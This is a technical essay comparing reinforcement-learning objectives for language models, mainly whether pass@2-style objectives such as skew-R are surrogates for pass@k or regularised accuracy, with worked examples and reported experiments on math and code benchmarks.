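1. The target is pass@2.
2. The success probability ρ is only an intermediate quantity in computing pass@2.
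3. The objective is an increasing function of pass@2.
4. Maximising an increasing function of the metric is ordinary surrogate maximisation, with nothing added to the metric.

The third premise is true, but it is not enough to make an objective a surrogate for pass@2. On a single prompt, every increasing function of ρ is also an increasing function of pass@2, so the premise holds for both GRPO's arcsine and plain accuracy. If it were enough, ordinary GRPO would already be a surrogate for both pass@2 and pass@100.

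One can repair the argument by measuring how closely the objective follows pass@2. An objective proportional to pass@2 would have a constant slope with respect to it. As ρ varies between 0.1 and 0.9, the slope of the disputed objective varies by a factor of 1.7, compared with 9 for accuracy and nearly 11 for GRPO's arcsine. The disputed objective therefore follows pass@2 more closely than the other two do, though only as a matter of degree.

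The arguments assume different targets, so both can be sound, each for people with that target. Much therefore depends on whether anyone's target really is pass@2.

### When pass@k is what users need

Thrampoulidis and colleagues justify the target on the grounds that users typically prompt a model several times and look through the responses for one that gives the desired answer. Such a user's success rate equals pass@k only if the user can recognise a correct answer on sight or has a program that can.

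*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much success depends on the checker's accuracy. A model with about a billion parameters answered school word problems correctly 20.9% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, pass@32 was 77.2%, and a perfect checker that picked one of the 32 reached the same figure. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random reduced success to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no checker, gave 45.5%. A checker that looked only at an answer's format was about as uninformative as a coin flip.

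For two attempts, we can work out the effect of an imperfect checker exactly. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The user takes the answer that it accepts, and chooses at random if it gives both answers the same verdict. The checker matters only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). The user then ends up with the correct answer with probability ½ + ½(t − f). Adding the probability ρ² that both are correct gives

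success = ρ + (t − f) · ρ(1 − ρ).

A perfect checker has t − f = 1, which gives pass@2, and a useless one has t − f = 0, which gives plain accuracy. The coefficient on the bonus looks like the strength of a regulariser, but here it measures the reliability of the checker. Dividing the gradient by twice the standard deviation, as before, turns this metric into

arcsin √ρ + (t − f) · √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

So an engineer who lowers the strength of the extra term from 1 to 0.8 could describe the change as weaker regularisation, or as training for users whose checker gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. A strength above 1 does not correspond to any checker, because t − f cannot exceed 1.

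Good checkers are not always available. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) found that a 117-billion-parameter model could choose well among answers from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When a model checked its own answers, it was less than twice as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. That puts t − f below ½, so at least half of the bonus from a second attempt is lost. Programs are easier to check, but *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) found that public tests captured much more of the possible gain from choosing among several programs than model-generated tests did.

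Even with a good checker, people may not want repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k, the probability that every attempt succeeds, for agents that customers rely on. For coding, where pass@k first became popular, it says the first attempt often matters most. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, is more critical, pointing out that a twenty-sided die has a pass@100 of 99.4% at rolling a 20. Brooker thinks a person who watched an agent fail nine times out of ten would call it junk, but makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no humans in the loop, which roughly describes the programmer with unit tests.

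Other researchers value pass@k as a measurement, whether or not anyone makes k attempts. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses it as a proxy for reasoning potential, on the grounds that training can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. *What Broke & Why* advises reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and not switching between them to make a result look better.

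Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k should remain a diagnostic and not become an objective. Yu observes that, on each prompt, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of ρ times a positive number, so it offers no new direction. This is correct for a single prompt but not for an average over prompts, where unequal gradient weights change the direction. Yu also objects that the training signal disappears when the model almost never succeeds, but this is equally true of training for accuracy. If ρ = 0.001, all 16 sampled answers are wrong 98% of the time, and neither objective then provides a training signal.

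The signal also fades on prompts the model already answers correctly almost every time. Yu objects to this, but the objection holds only if single answers matter. For a user with two attempts and a perfect checker, raising ρ from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance of success only from 0.99 to 1, so there is little reason to work on that improvement.

Some people train on pass@k and still care mainly about pass@1. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* calls pass@1 the more important metric in practice and looks for ways to transfer the gains from pass@k training to it. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) similarly asks how useful verified answers from search are as training data once the deployed system no longer searches. Matrenok and colleagues recommend training on pass@k to counter *sharpening*, in which training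 concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily.

For researchers in this position, the first premise of the surrogate argument is false, because they use pass@k as a means to better single answers or broader abilities, much as people use regularisers. The argument is stronger when someone will really make k attempts and check them, but k is then rarely 2. Thrampoulidis and colleagues evaluate models at values of k up to 256, and an objective built for pass@2 is not obviously a surrogate for pass@256.

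### Other ways to split the objective

Suppose, then, that the target is the 0/1 reward. The regularisation argument still needs its fourth premise, that the extra term peaks at ρ = ½, and this depends on how one splits the objective. Take c · arcsin √ρ as the data-fitting term, for some positive number c. The derivative of the remainder is

(2 − c − 2ρ)/(2√(ρ(1 − ρ))),

which is zero at ρ = 1 − c/2. By choosing c between 0 and 2, we can therefore put the peak of the "regulariser" anywhere we like.

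| Data-fitting term | Remainder is largest at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 · arcsin √ρ | ρ = 0.75 |
| arcsin √ρ | ρ = 0.5 |
| 1.5 · arcsin √ρ | ρ = 0.25 |
| 2 arcsin √ρ | ρ = 0 |
| ρ | ρ = 0.5 |
| pass@2 | ρ = 1 |

GRPO's objective at its usual scale, 2 arcsin √ρ, is also the natural choice of data-fitting term for isolating the change skew-R makes, since multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − ρ̂ means subtracting ρ̂ times that update. The remainder is then √(ρ(1 − ρ)) − arcsin √ρ, which falls from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1. It penalises success at every level, so it cannot reasonably be described as encouraging the model to stay undecided. With pass@2 as the data-fitting term, the remainder rises all the way to ρ = 1 and so does not penalise success.

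Multiplying an objective by a constant only changes the step size, so the training rule does not determine the value of c. But a defender of the regularisation reading could propose the convention that the remainder must be zero both when the model always fails and when it always succeeds, as variance and entropy are, in which case c has to be 1.

This convention is reasonable and makes the split unique. However, any curve that has the same endpoints as arcsin √ρ and lies above it in between will then contain such a hump. For example, arcsin √(pass@2) equals arcsin √ρ plus a remainder that is zero at both ends and peaks at ρ = ⅔. The hump means only that one curve is higher than the other in the middle, and we need further evidence before we can say that it prevents overfitting.

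We can regroup the terms of other regularised objectives too. In ridge regression, though, there is a reason to keep squared error separate from the penalty, because people use squared error on its own to measure fit. People rarely, if ever, report arcsin √ρ as a measure of success, at any scale.

### The five questions applied to the extra term

Even if we accept the split with c = 1, the term √(ρ(1 − ρ)) does poorly on the five questions from "What makes an added term a regulariser".

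The term depends only on the fit to the training data. Because it is a function of ρ, it has the same value for any two models with equal success probabilities on every prompt. A model that gives the same wrong answer half the time therefore gets the same bonus as a model that is wrong equally often but gives a hundred different wrong answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest that the term maintains diversity among wrong answers, which might lead to other solutions. If it does lead to more varied solutions, it must do so indirectly, through the course of training.

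Yu describes how this can go wrong for pass@k in general. Suppose a problem has two kinds of correct solution and the model produces one of them with probability 0.001. Sixteen samples will include that kind less than 2% of the time. The rest of the time, training can only reinforce the kind the model already finds.

Like the variance bonus in pass@2, the term's average can differ when success is spread differently across prompts. For two prompts, the average is 0.5 if both success probabilities are 0.5, and 0.3 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. This difference reflects which training prompts the model solves, though.

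Next, the term does not move the optimum away from a perfect fit. Thrampoulidis and colleagues acknowledge that the whole objective still peaks at ρ = 1. If we give the term a strength λ, the peak stays at ρ = 1 for every λ up to 1 and then moves to

ρ = (1 + λ)/(2λ),

which is 0.83 for λ = 1.5 and 0.75 for λ = 2. The strength in the disputed objective, λ = 1, is therefore the largest that leaves the optimum at perfect success. It is also the largest that describes two attempts with a real checker. Above it, the surrogate description in terms of two attempts is no longer available, and the term begins to do what premise 4 of the regularisation argument needs.

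Thrampoulidis and colleagues think that stronger regularisation might generalise better, and they propose a version with an adjustable strength:

2 arcsin √ρ + λ · H(ρ), where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

H is the entropy of the 0/1 reward. They put the largest λ that keeps the maximum at ρ = 1 at about 1.5. More exactly, a second, lower peak appears below ρ = 1 at that λ, and it overtakes the peak at ρ = 1 only when λ reaches about 1.85. Between these two values, training could settle at the lower peak even though perfect success would score higher.

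When perfect success is out of reach, the extra term changes the best attainable model even at λ = 1. In the earlier case of two competing prompts, with 2ρ₁ + ρ₂ ≤ 1, adding the extra term to GRPO's arcsine moves the optimal (ρ₁, ρ₂) from (0, 1) to about (0.23, 0.54). Mean accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.39, and mean pass@2 rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Someone who wants accuracy can say the term sacrificed some fit, as a regulariser would, while someone who wants pass@2 can say it improved the fit.

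Whether the term improves accuracy on unseen problems is an empirical question, covered in "What training experiments show". Even with unlimited data, the term would not fade as the ridge penalty does, because it is an average over prompts, like the rest of the objective. A user with two attempts would want to keep it, but anyone who added it only to prevent overfitting would have to remove it by hand.

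The historical evidence on whether the term was added from outside is mixed. In GRPO for pass@2, the term follows from the metric. Skew-R modifies GRPO, but it was derived from a rule with an explicit pass@k part, so its derivation doesn't show that its inventors were adding a regulariser to accuracy.

### How well the surrogate follows pass@2

The surrogate reading requires the objective to rank models in the same order as mean pass@2. We can test this by comparing an uneven model, which always solves one prompt and solves another with probability 0.28, with an even model, which solves both prompts with probability 0.5 each.

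| Average over the two prompts | Uneven model (1.0, 0.28) | Even model (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.640 | 0.500 |
| Pass@2 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) | 1.289 | 1.285 |

The even model has the higher pass@2 but the lower surrogate. The reverse was true for the two hard prompts in the section "What a monotone transformation preserves and when it gives a surrogate", where the even model had the lower pass@2 but the higher surrogate.

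Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −F''/F', explains both cases. It is 1/(1 − ρ) for pass@2 and 1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) for the surrogate, and the two are equal at ρ = ½. The surrogate penalises uneven success more than pass@2 does when ρ is below ½ and less when ρ is above it, so it tends to give too much weight to evenness among hard prompts and too little among easy ones.

Such reversals can make little difference to pass@2. Here the uneven model's pass@2 is only 0.009 lower than the even model's. On the competing prompts, maximising the surrogate gives a mean pass@2 of 0.598, out of a best attainable 0.600. GRPO's arcsine gives 0.50 there, so the extra term removes nearly all of the shortfall.

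The surrogate reading also leaves the division by the standard deviation unexplained, although it removes the need to justify √(ρ(1 − ρ)). Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive a pass@2 version of RLOO that follows the gradient of pass@2 without bias and without any surrogate. GRPO for pass@2 adds the division, which causes the reversals and needs a reason here just as it does in ordinary GRPO.

With small groups of answers, the division matters less. If both rules use four answers per prompt, the expected payoff under GRPO for pass@2 is 0.747 for the uneven model and 0.759 for the even one, so the even model ranks higher, as it does on pass@2. Under skew-R, the payoffs are 0.695 and 0.631, so the uneven model ranks higher, as it does on accuracy. At that group size, "surrogate for pass@2" describes GRPO for pass@2 well and skew-R poorly, even though the two rules have the same objective in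 the population limit.

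## Pass@k training as 0/1 training with a prompt-dependent penalty

The term √(ρ(1 − ρ)) is a doubtful regulariser because it depends only on the success probability. Matrenok and colleagues read pass@k as regularised accuracy in a different way, with an ordinary KL penalty as the regulariser. They prove that the best model for pass@k with a KL penalty of strength β is also the best model for the plain 0/1 reward with a KL penalty whose strength varies from prompt to prompt in a particular way.

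### Where the penalty strength comes from

Take one prompt, on which the reference model succeeds with probability Q. The objective is

1 − (1 − ρ)^k − β · KL.

Of the KL's three parts, pass@k gains nothing from the divergence among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, so the best model keeps the reference model's proportions within each group. What remains is a function of ρ:

1 − (1 − ρ)^k − β · [ρ log(ρ/Q) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − Q))].

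At the optimal success probability p*, the derivative is zero, which gives

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · log(odds of p* / odds of Q), where the odds of p are p/(1 − p).

The left side is what a small rise in ρ adds to pass@k, and the right side is what it costs in penalty. As p* goes from 0 to 1, the left side never rises and the right side climbs from −∞ to +∞, so there is exactly one solution. It lies above Q, because at Q the right side is still zero. (If Q is exactly 0, any model that ever succeeds has an infinite KL, so the best model never succeeds.)

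For the 0/1 reward with a penalty of strength b, the same steps give

1 = b · log(odds of p* / odds of Q).

Dividing the pass@k condition by k(1 − p*)^(k−1) turns it into this one, with

b = β/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)).

The two problems therefore have the same p*, and since both keep the reference model's proportions, they have the same best model.

One can also leave the penalty at β and multiply the reward by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), because only the ratio of reward to penalty strength affects the optimum. This multiplier is the gradient weight of pass@k, frozen at the value it has at p*. (GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation, so Matrenok and colleagues apply it after the division, and call that version an empirical extension of their theory.)

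Most of this is not specific to pass@k, since any concave F gives a penalty strength of β/F'(p*). *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) had already proved a more general result about win rates, which measure how often a model's output beats that of the original model. For any procedure that selects the final output, the best model under a KL penalty also solves the ordinary problem with a transformed reward, equal to the derivative of the win rate at the optimum.

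Mroueh's equation for GRPO also has this form, with 1/√(p*(1 − p*)) on the left. But the arcsine is convex above ½, so the equation can have more than one solution. For β = 1 and Q = 0.1, it has one at the resting point of about 0.45 and another near 0.97, where the penalised objective has a minimum.

### Two prompts at β = 0.5

Matrenok and colleagues use β = 0.5 in their illustrations. Suppose k = 2 and the reference model succeeds half the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another. For the first prompt, the equation is 2(1 − p*) = 0.5 · log(p*/(1 − p*)). Both sides are about 0.52 at p* = 0.74, so the penalty strength is 0.5/0.52, or 0.96. For the second prompt, both sides of the corresponding equation are about 1.23 at p* = 0.38, so the strength is 0.5/1.23, or 0.41.

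| Objective, with β = 0.5 | Q = 0.5: success / penalty strength | Q = 0.05: success / penalty strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.39 / 0.40 |

The last row applies the general formula to the disputed objective, which is very close to pass@2 here. This supports calling it a surrogate for pass@2, at least under a KL penalty of this strength.

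The KL summed over the two prompts is 0.61 for the model trained on the 0/1 reward and 0.63 for the one trained on pass@2. The two models move about equally far from the reference model, but training on pass@2 shifts most of the movement from the easy prompt to the hard one. Mean accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.56, and mean pass@2 rises from 0.73 to 0.78.

The adapted strength equals β when 2(1 − p*) = 1, that is, when p* = ½. At β = 0.5 this happens on prompts with Q of about 0.12. Pass@2 training has a weaker penalty than ordinary training on harder prompts and a stronger one on easier prompts. The bonus ρ(1 − ρ) also peaks at this dividing line of ½. Pass@2 training can therefore be described as accuracy training with more regularisation only on the easier prompts.

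### What this does for the dispute

Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that their extra term works "at the reward level", unlike the usual regularisers, which act on the model's parameters or its distribution over answers. Matrenok and colleagues supply a regulariser of the usual kind, the KL penalty. Someone who cares about single answers can therefore describe pass@k training as accuracy training with a regulariser, in the usual sense, that tightens as prompts get easier.

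However, the strength of that regulariser comes from the pass@k target. It depends on k, which is in the formula only because somebody decided to maximise pass@k.

*EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the KL penalty when the model succeeds and relaxes it when the model fails, but doesn't derive this from pass@k. Lin, Gong and colleagues reason that a struggling model needs room to explore and a successful one needs protection from overfitting. They multiply β by an increasing function of the average accuracy over a whole batch, so easy and hard prompts in the same batch get the same penalty strength. If another function worked better on new problems, they could switch to it without changing their goal. In Matrenok and colleagues' method, k and β determine the penalty strength on every prompt, and different strengths would generally lead to a model that isn't the best one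 for pass@k.

This result only redistributes an existing KL penalty across prompts. If β = 0, the adapted strength is zero on every prompt and no regulariser is left. Akaike's criterion looks similar, because its penalty follows from the target and still regularises, but Akaike's derivation introduces that penalty. This result can't settle whether √(ρ(1 − ρ)) is a regulariser, because the equivalence between skew-R and GRPO for pass@2 involves no KL penalty.

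The proof also treats every prompt separately, as if training could reach the best success probability on each. In a real model the prompts share parameters, and *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* showed that this is why a step that raises pass@k can lower accuracy. Sharing parameters can also break the equivalence. For example, if training can only multiply the odds of success by the same factor on both of the prompts above, the three objectives have different optima.

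| Objective averaged over the two prompts | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@2, penalty 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled 0/1 reward, penalty 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0/1 reward, adapted penalty | 0.81 | 0.19 |

On each prompt, the rescaled objective is k(1 − p*)^(k−1) times the adapted-penalty objective, so both peak at the same place, but they contribute differently to an average over prompts. The adapted penalty gives the easy prompt relatively more weight, and because the penalty on that prompt is strong, it also limits improvement on the hard prompt. In this example, rescaling the reward imitates pass@2 better.

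### Rewards with more than two values

When code earns partial credit, such as the fraction of tests it passes, the counterpart of pass@k is best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k answers. Raising one answer's reward slightly above u improves the highest of k only if the other k − 1 answers score no more than u. If F*(u) is the probability that an answer from the optimal model scores at most u, this has probability F*(u)^(k−1). Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimal model multiplies the reference probability of an answer with reward r by exp(S(r)/β), up to a constant, where

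S(r) = k · ∫ F*(u)^(k−1) du, from the lowest reward up to r.

Ordinary training with S(r) in place of r therefore has the same optimum. With 0/1 rewards, F* equals 1 − p* between 0 and 1, so S(1) is again the multiplier k(1 − p*)^(k−1).

The penalty version needs one strength b per prompt such that r/b = S(r)/β for every reward r. Such a b exists when there are two possible rewards, because a straight line through zero can pass through any one other point. With three or more, S is usually curved, so no single b works for every r.

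For example, let the rewards be 0, 0.5 and 1, each with reference probability ⅓, and let k = 2 and β = 0.5. The optimal probabilities are about 0.17, 0.25 and 0.58, and the transformed rewards are 0, 0.17 and 0.60. To get the same probabilities from the original rewards, the penalty strength would have to be 1.43 for an answer with reward 0.5 and 0.84 for an answer with reward 1.

Using a different strength for each answer doesn't work, because the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is then divided by different strengths and no longer cancels. In the example, if the zero-reward answers also have a strength of 1.43, the probability of full marks is 0.62 instead of 0.58.

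The transformation is hard to use in practice because F* depends on the optimal model, and computing it requires a good estimate of the whole distribution of rewards on each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by replacing each reward with its rank, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. For ranks, there is an explicit formula that depends only on k and β. Their experiments on code therefore test a close variant of best-of-k.

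### The experiments

Matrenok and colleagues call their method KAPPO. Before training, they sample 30 answers per prompt from the reference model, use them to estimate Q, and solve for p*. They then add the adapted reward or penalty to an existing algorithm, such as A\*PO or DPO. A\*PO needs one new answer per prompt and uses regression to move that answer's probability towards its value under the known optimum. DPO learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer.

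The models were OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base, chosen because neither had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. They were trained on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. The final test was AIME 2026, which is harder than MATH and was released after both models.

On AIME 2026, A\*PO with k = 1 usually gained most on a single attempt, but its lead over the starting model shrank with more attempts. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less on a single attempt but consistently overtook k = 1 at larger numbers of attempts. DPO with k = 2 likewise overtook ordinary DPO. The paper reports these results as curves. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth over three percentage points.

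The pattern was similar for code. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on LeetCode problems and tested on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming tasks. As the number of attempts increased, the starting model eventually caught up with the model trained with k = 1, while models trained with k above 1 kept more of their advantage over the starting model.

The main comparison is with direct pass@k training. It uses the method from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), which needs at least k new answers per prompt. The percentages below are for the hardest level of the MATH test set.

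| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | none | 37.4 | 50.9 | 63.2 |
| | A\*PO, k = 2 | 65.3 | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| | direct, k = 2 | 66.1 | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| | A\*PO, k = 4 | 64.5 | 76.5 | 84.4 |
| | direct, k = 4 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 23.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| | A\*PO, k = 2 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 79.4 |
| | direct, k = 2 | 59.9 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| | A\*PO, k = 4 | 57.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
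| | direct, k = 4 | 57.9 | 69.9 | 78.7 |

When the number of attempts matches the k used in training, the two methods always score within half a point of each other. Matrenok and colleagues take this as support for their central prediction, but it is weaker support than it looks, because two methods can easily agree when k, which is supposed to matter, makes so little difference. On pass@4, the models trained for k = 2 did as well as those trained for k = 4, or slightly better. By contrast, in Walder and Karkhanis's own experiments on MATH with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, training for k = 4 beat training for k = 2 on pass@4 by 2.0 and 2.4 points. Matrenok and colleagues also used the problems in the table to choose which version of each model to keep, although they report similar agreement on AIME 2026.

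How much computation A\*PO saves depends on how often its initial samples are reused. A run of 1,000 steps generates 128,000 answers with A\*PO, compared with 256,000 for direct training with k = 2 and 512,000 with k = 4. The initial sampling adds 225,000 answers per model, so a single A\*PO run with k = 2 generates more answers in total than direct training does. But the sampling took only half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and every later run on the same model and problems can reuse the samples.

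The experiments depart further from the theory in their choice of β. The A\*PO runs on MATH used values between 0.00025 and 0.001, at least 500 times smaller than the 0.5 used in the illustrations. At β = 0.001 and k = 2, the equation gives a p* of more than 0.99 for both prompts worked out above, so the best models for pass@2 and for accuracy are almost the same. The trained models were far below that level on the MATH test problems. If the adapted rewards helped, they probably did so through how they distributed effort during training.

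At this β, that distribution is nearly binary. A prompt that the reference model solved in 29 of its 30 attempts gets a reward multiplier of about 0.003, one that it solved once gets 0.009, and one that it never solved gets 2, more than 200 times as much. At β = 0.1, which Matrenok and colleagues use to study errors in estimating Q, the multiplier for no successes is only about four times the multiplier for one. In the runs, then, the method mostly separated problems with no correct answer among the first 30 from all the others, which is a much cruder rule than the smooth curve in the theory.

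## What each description says about incentives

When people say that a training objective "encourages" a behaviour, they may mean that the objective is highest when the model does it, that the next update moves the model towards it, or that the finished model does it. One of these can be true without the others, because training may stop far from the objective's highest point, and because an update made for one prompt also changes the model's responses to other prompts.

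Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that skew-R's extra term encourages the model to keep some probability on wrong answers. Whether this is true depends on which of the three meanings of "encourages" one has in mind.

### The push on a single prompt

With many samples, skew-R maximises arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)), and the slopes of the two terms add up to its gradient weight.

| ρ | Slope of arcsin √ρ | Slope of √(ρ(1 − ρ)) | Skew-R (sum) | GRPO |
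|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | −1.33 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 5.03 | −4.92 | 0.10 | 10.05 |

At ρ = 0.9, the extra term alone would push success down, but the data-fitting term pushes it up more strongly. The sum is positive at every ρ below 1, so skew-R never rewards failure on a prompt. Its upward push is a tenth as strong as GRPO's at ρ = 0.9 and a hundredth as strong at 0.99. Likewise, when 90% of answers are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.3 under skew-R and −3 under GRPO.

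Thrampoulidis and colleagues also describe the regulariser as "an opposing force" that may prevent overfitting, particularly to easy training examples. But it opposes the data-fitting term only above ρ = ½. At ρ = 0.1 it adds 1.33 to a slope of 1.67, so it speeds up fitting on hard prompts. It should therefore make a model more likely to memorise one lucky answer to a hard problem.

A weak push does leave more wrong answers if training stops early. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of success on one prompt, and starts at ρ = ½. If skew-R's step size is doubled so that it and GRPO push equally hard at the start, skew-R reaches only about ρ = 0.92 by the time GRPO reaches 0.99. But with more steps, skew-R would reach 0.99 too.

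### Turning the extra term up

The variant with an entropy bonus behaves differently. Its objective is 2 arcsin √ρ + λ · H(ρ), where H is the entropy of the 0/1 reward, and its slope is

1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) − λ · log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

| ρ | Slope at λ = 1 | λ = 1.7 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.53 | 7.07 | 7.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | −0.40 | −1.06 |
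| 0.99 | 5.46 | 2.24 | 0.86 |

The objective never falls as ρ rises until λ exceeds about 1.509, the value at which its slope first reaches zero, at ρ ≈ 0.917. For another point to beat ρ = 1, the bonus λ · H(ρ) must offset the drop in the arcsine term from its value at ρ = 1, which is 2 arcsin √(1 − ρ). The smallest λ for which this happens is about 1.852, at ρ ≈ 0.79.

Between the two thresholds, the objective is highest at ρ = 1, but its gradient does not always point there. At λ = 1.7 the objective rises to 3.067 at ρ ≈ 0.82, falls to 3.022 at ρ ≈ 0.97, and rises again to 3.142 at ρ = 1. A prompt that starts at ρ = ½ gets stuck at 0.82, while one that starts above 0.97 reaches 1. At λ = 2 the maximum is at ρ ≈ 0.765, so even a perfect optimiser would leave almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

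There are two thresholds because the arcsine steepens faster than entropy near ρ = 1. However large λ is, the objective still increases with ρ in a small enough neighbourhood of 1. The term √(ρ(1 − ρ)) steepens as fast as the arcsine, so if it replaces entropy, the maximum moves away from ρ = 1 as soon as the term's strength exceeds 1.

The stretch just below ρ = 1 disappears when groups are small. With eight answers per prompt, for example, the observed success rate cannot fall between 7/8 and 1. When seven of the eight are correct and λ = 1.7, the rule multiplies GRPO's advantages by −0.09, so each correct answer gets an advantage of −0.04 and the wrong one gets +0.25. When all eight are correct, there is no update. The average push then changes sign only once, and training settles at about ρ = 0.935 whether it starts above or below that value.

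Above λ ≈ 1.51, then, the rule pushes success down on some prompts. The objective also stops being a surrogate for any of the metrics in the dispute. Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k always rise with ρ, so any increasing function of one of them must too, but this objective sometimes falls as ρ rises. It could be a monotone surrogate only for a metric that sometimes falls as the chance of success rises, and it is hard to think of a user who wants one. At λ = 1 the objective rises everywhere, so this test does not exclude either description.

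Even at λ = 1, the rule redistributes effort less consistently than the usual explanation suggests. Thrampoulidis and colleagues say the entropy term favours prompts on which the model is "undecided" over ones it already gets right. With many samples, however, the rule keeps more of GRPO's push at ρ = 0.99 (54%) than at ρ = 0.9 (34%), whereas Skew-R keeps 1% at ρ = 0.99 and 10% at ρ = 0.9.

### When prompts pull against each other

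The analysis above treats each prompt separately. Because prompts share parameters, the average gradients of pass@k and accuracy can point in opposing directions, in which case a small step that raises pass@k lowers accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* works out when this happens.

The paper gives each prompt an *agreement score*, a, which is the inner product of that prompt's ∇ρ with the average ∇ρ over all prompts. If a is positive, improving the prompt also improves mean accuracy. If it is negative, improving the prompt costs more elsewhere than it gains. Accuracy and pass@k conflict exactly when

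average over prompts of k(1 − ρ)^(k−1) · a < 0.

Without the weights, this average is the squared length of the accuracy gradient, so it can't be negative. A conflict can therefore occur only if some prompts have negative agreement and pass@k gives them enough weight.

The same condition applies to any objective F, with F'(ρ) replacing the pass@k weight. Suppose two easy prompts have ρ = 0.9 and a hard one has ρ = 0.05, and that a small increase in the hard prompt's ρ lowers each easy prompt's ρ by the same amount, and vice versa. The step favours the easy prompts if 2F'(0.9) > F'(0.05).

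| Objective | Push from the two easy prompts | Push from the hard prompt | Accuracy after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.00 | 1.00 | rises |
| GRPO | 6.67 | 4.59 | rises |
| Pass@2 | 0.40 | 1.90 | falls |
| Skew-R | 0.67 | 4.36 | falls |

Skew-R pushes success up on all three prompts, but success on the easy ones falls because their push is too weak to offset the hard prompt's. So the positive sign in the single-prompt analysis does not guarantee that success will rise.

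A larger k makes the imbalance worse. In this example the hard prompt's pass@k weight is 9.5^(k−1) times an easy prompt's. The paper proves that a conflict is certain above some k, provided that the prompts with clearly negative agreement are all harder than the rest. If they succeed at most a fraction ε of the time and the others at least δ, the threshold is

k* = 1 + log R / log((1 − ε)/(1 − δ)).

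R is the ratio of an upper bound on the total agreement of the other prompts to a lower bound on the total disagreement of the interfering ones. With R = 18, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, k* is about 5.9. According to the paper, this separation by difficulty may not hold in practice. If no prompt has negative agreement, no value of k produces a conflict.

### Prompts that look alike

The paper's toy example has two prompts that look almost the same to the model but have opposite correct answers. The model succeeds on the first with probability 0.86 and on the second with probability 0.10. Pass@10 weights the first by about 0.0000002 and the second by 3.9. One large step on pass@10 raises mean pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers accuracy from 0.48 to 0.46.

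The claim about wrong answers is true in an extreme version of this. Suppose the model can't tell two kinds of prompt apart at all, and the right answer is A for 60% of the prompts and B for the other 40%. The model can then only choose how often to say A.

Always saying A maximises both accuracy and GRPO's arcsine objective. Saying A 60% of the time maximises both pass@2 and skew-R's objective. Always saying A gives an accuracy of 0.60 and a pass@2 of 0.60, while saying it 60% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.52 and a pass@2 of 0.76. The optimum for skew-R here therefore leaves 48% of the answers wrong, even though its extra term has its ordinary strength.

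If the split is 50–50, all mixtures score the same under accuracy and GRPO, and only the extra term makes an even mixture score highest. This is fair evidence for the regularisation reading, but the surrogate reading explains the mixing at least as well, because a person with two guesses and a way to check them would also want the guesses to differ. The situation is probably common on new problems, where a model often has several plausible approaches and there is no way to tell in advance which will work.

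### One fall in accuracy, two verdicts

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* tests for these conflicts in real models. The test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 86 MATH problems with success rates below 0.10 and 464 with rates above 0.85. The mean agreement score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@32 weights. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones, and the mean fell from +0.030 to −0.274.

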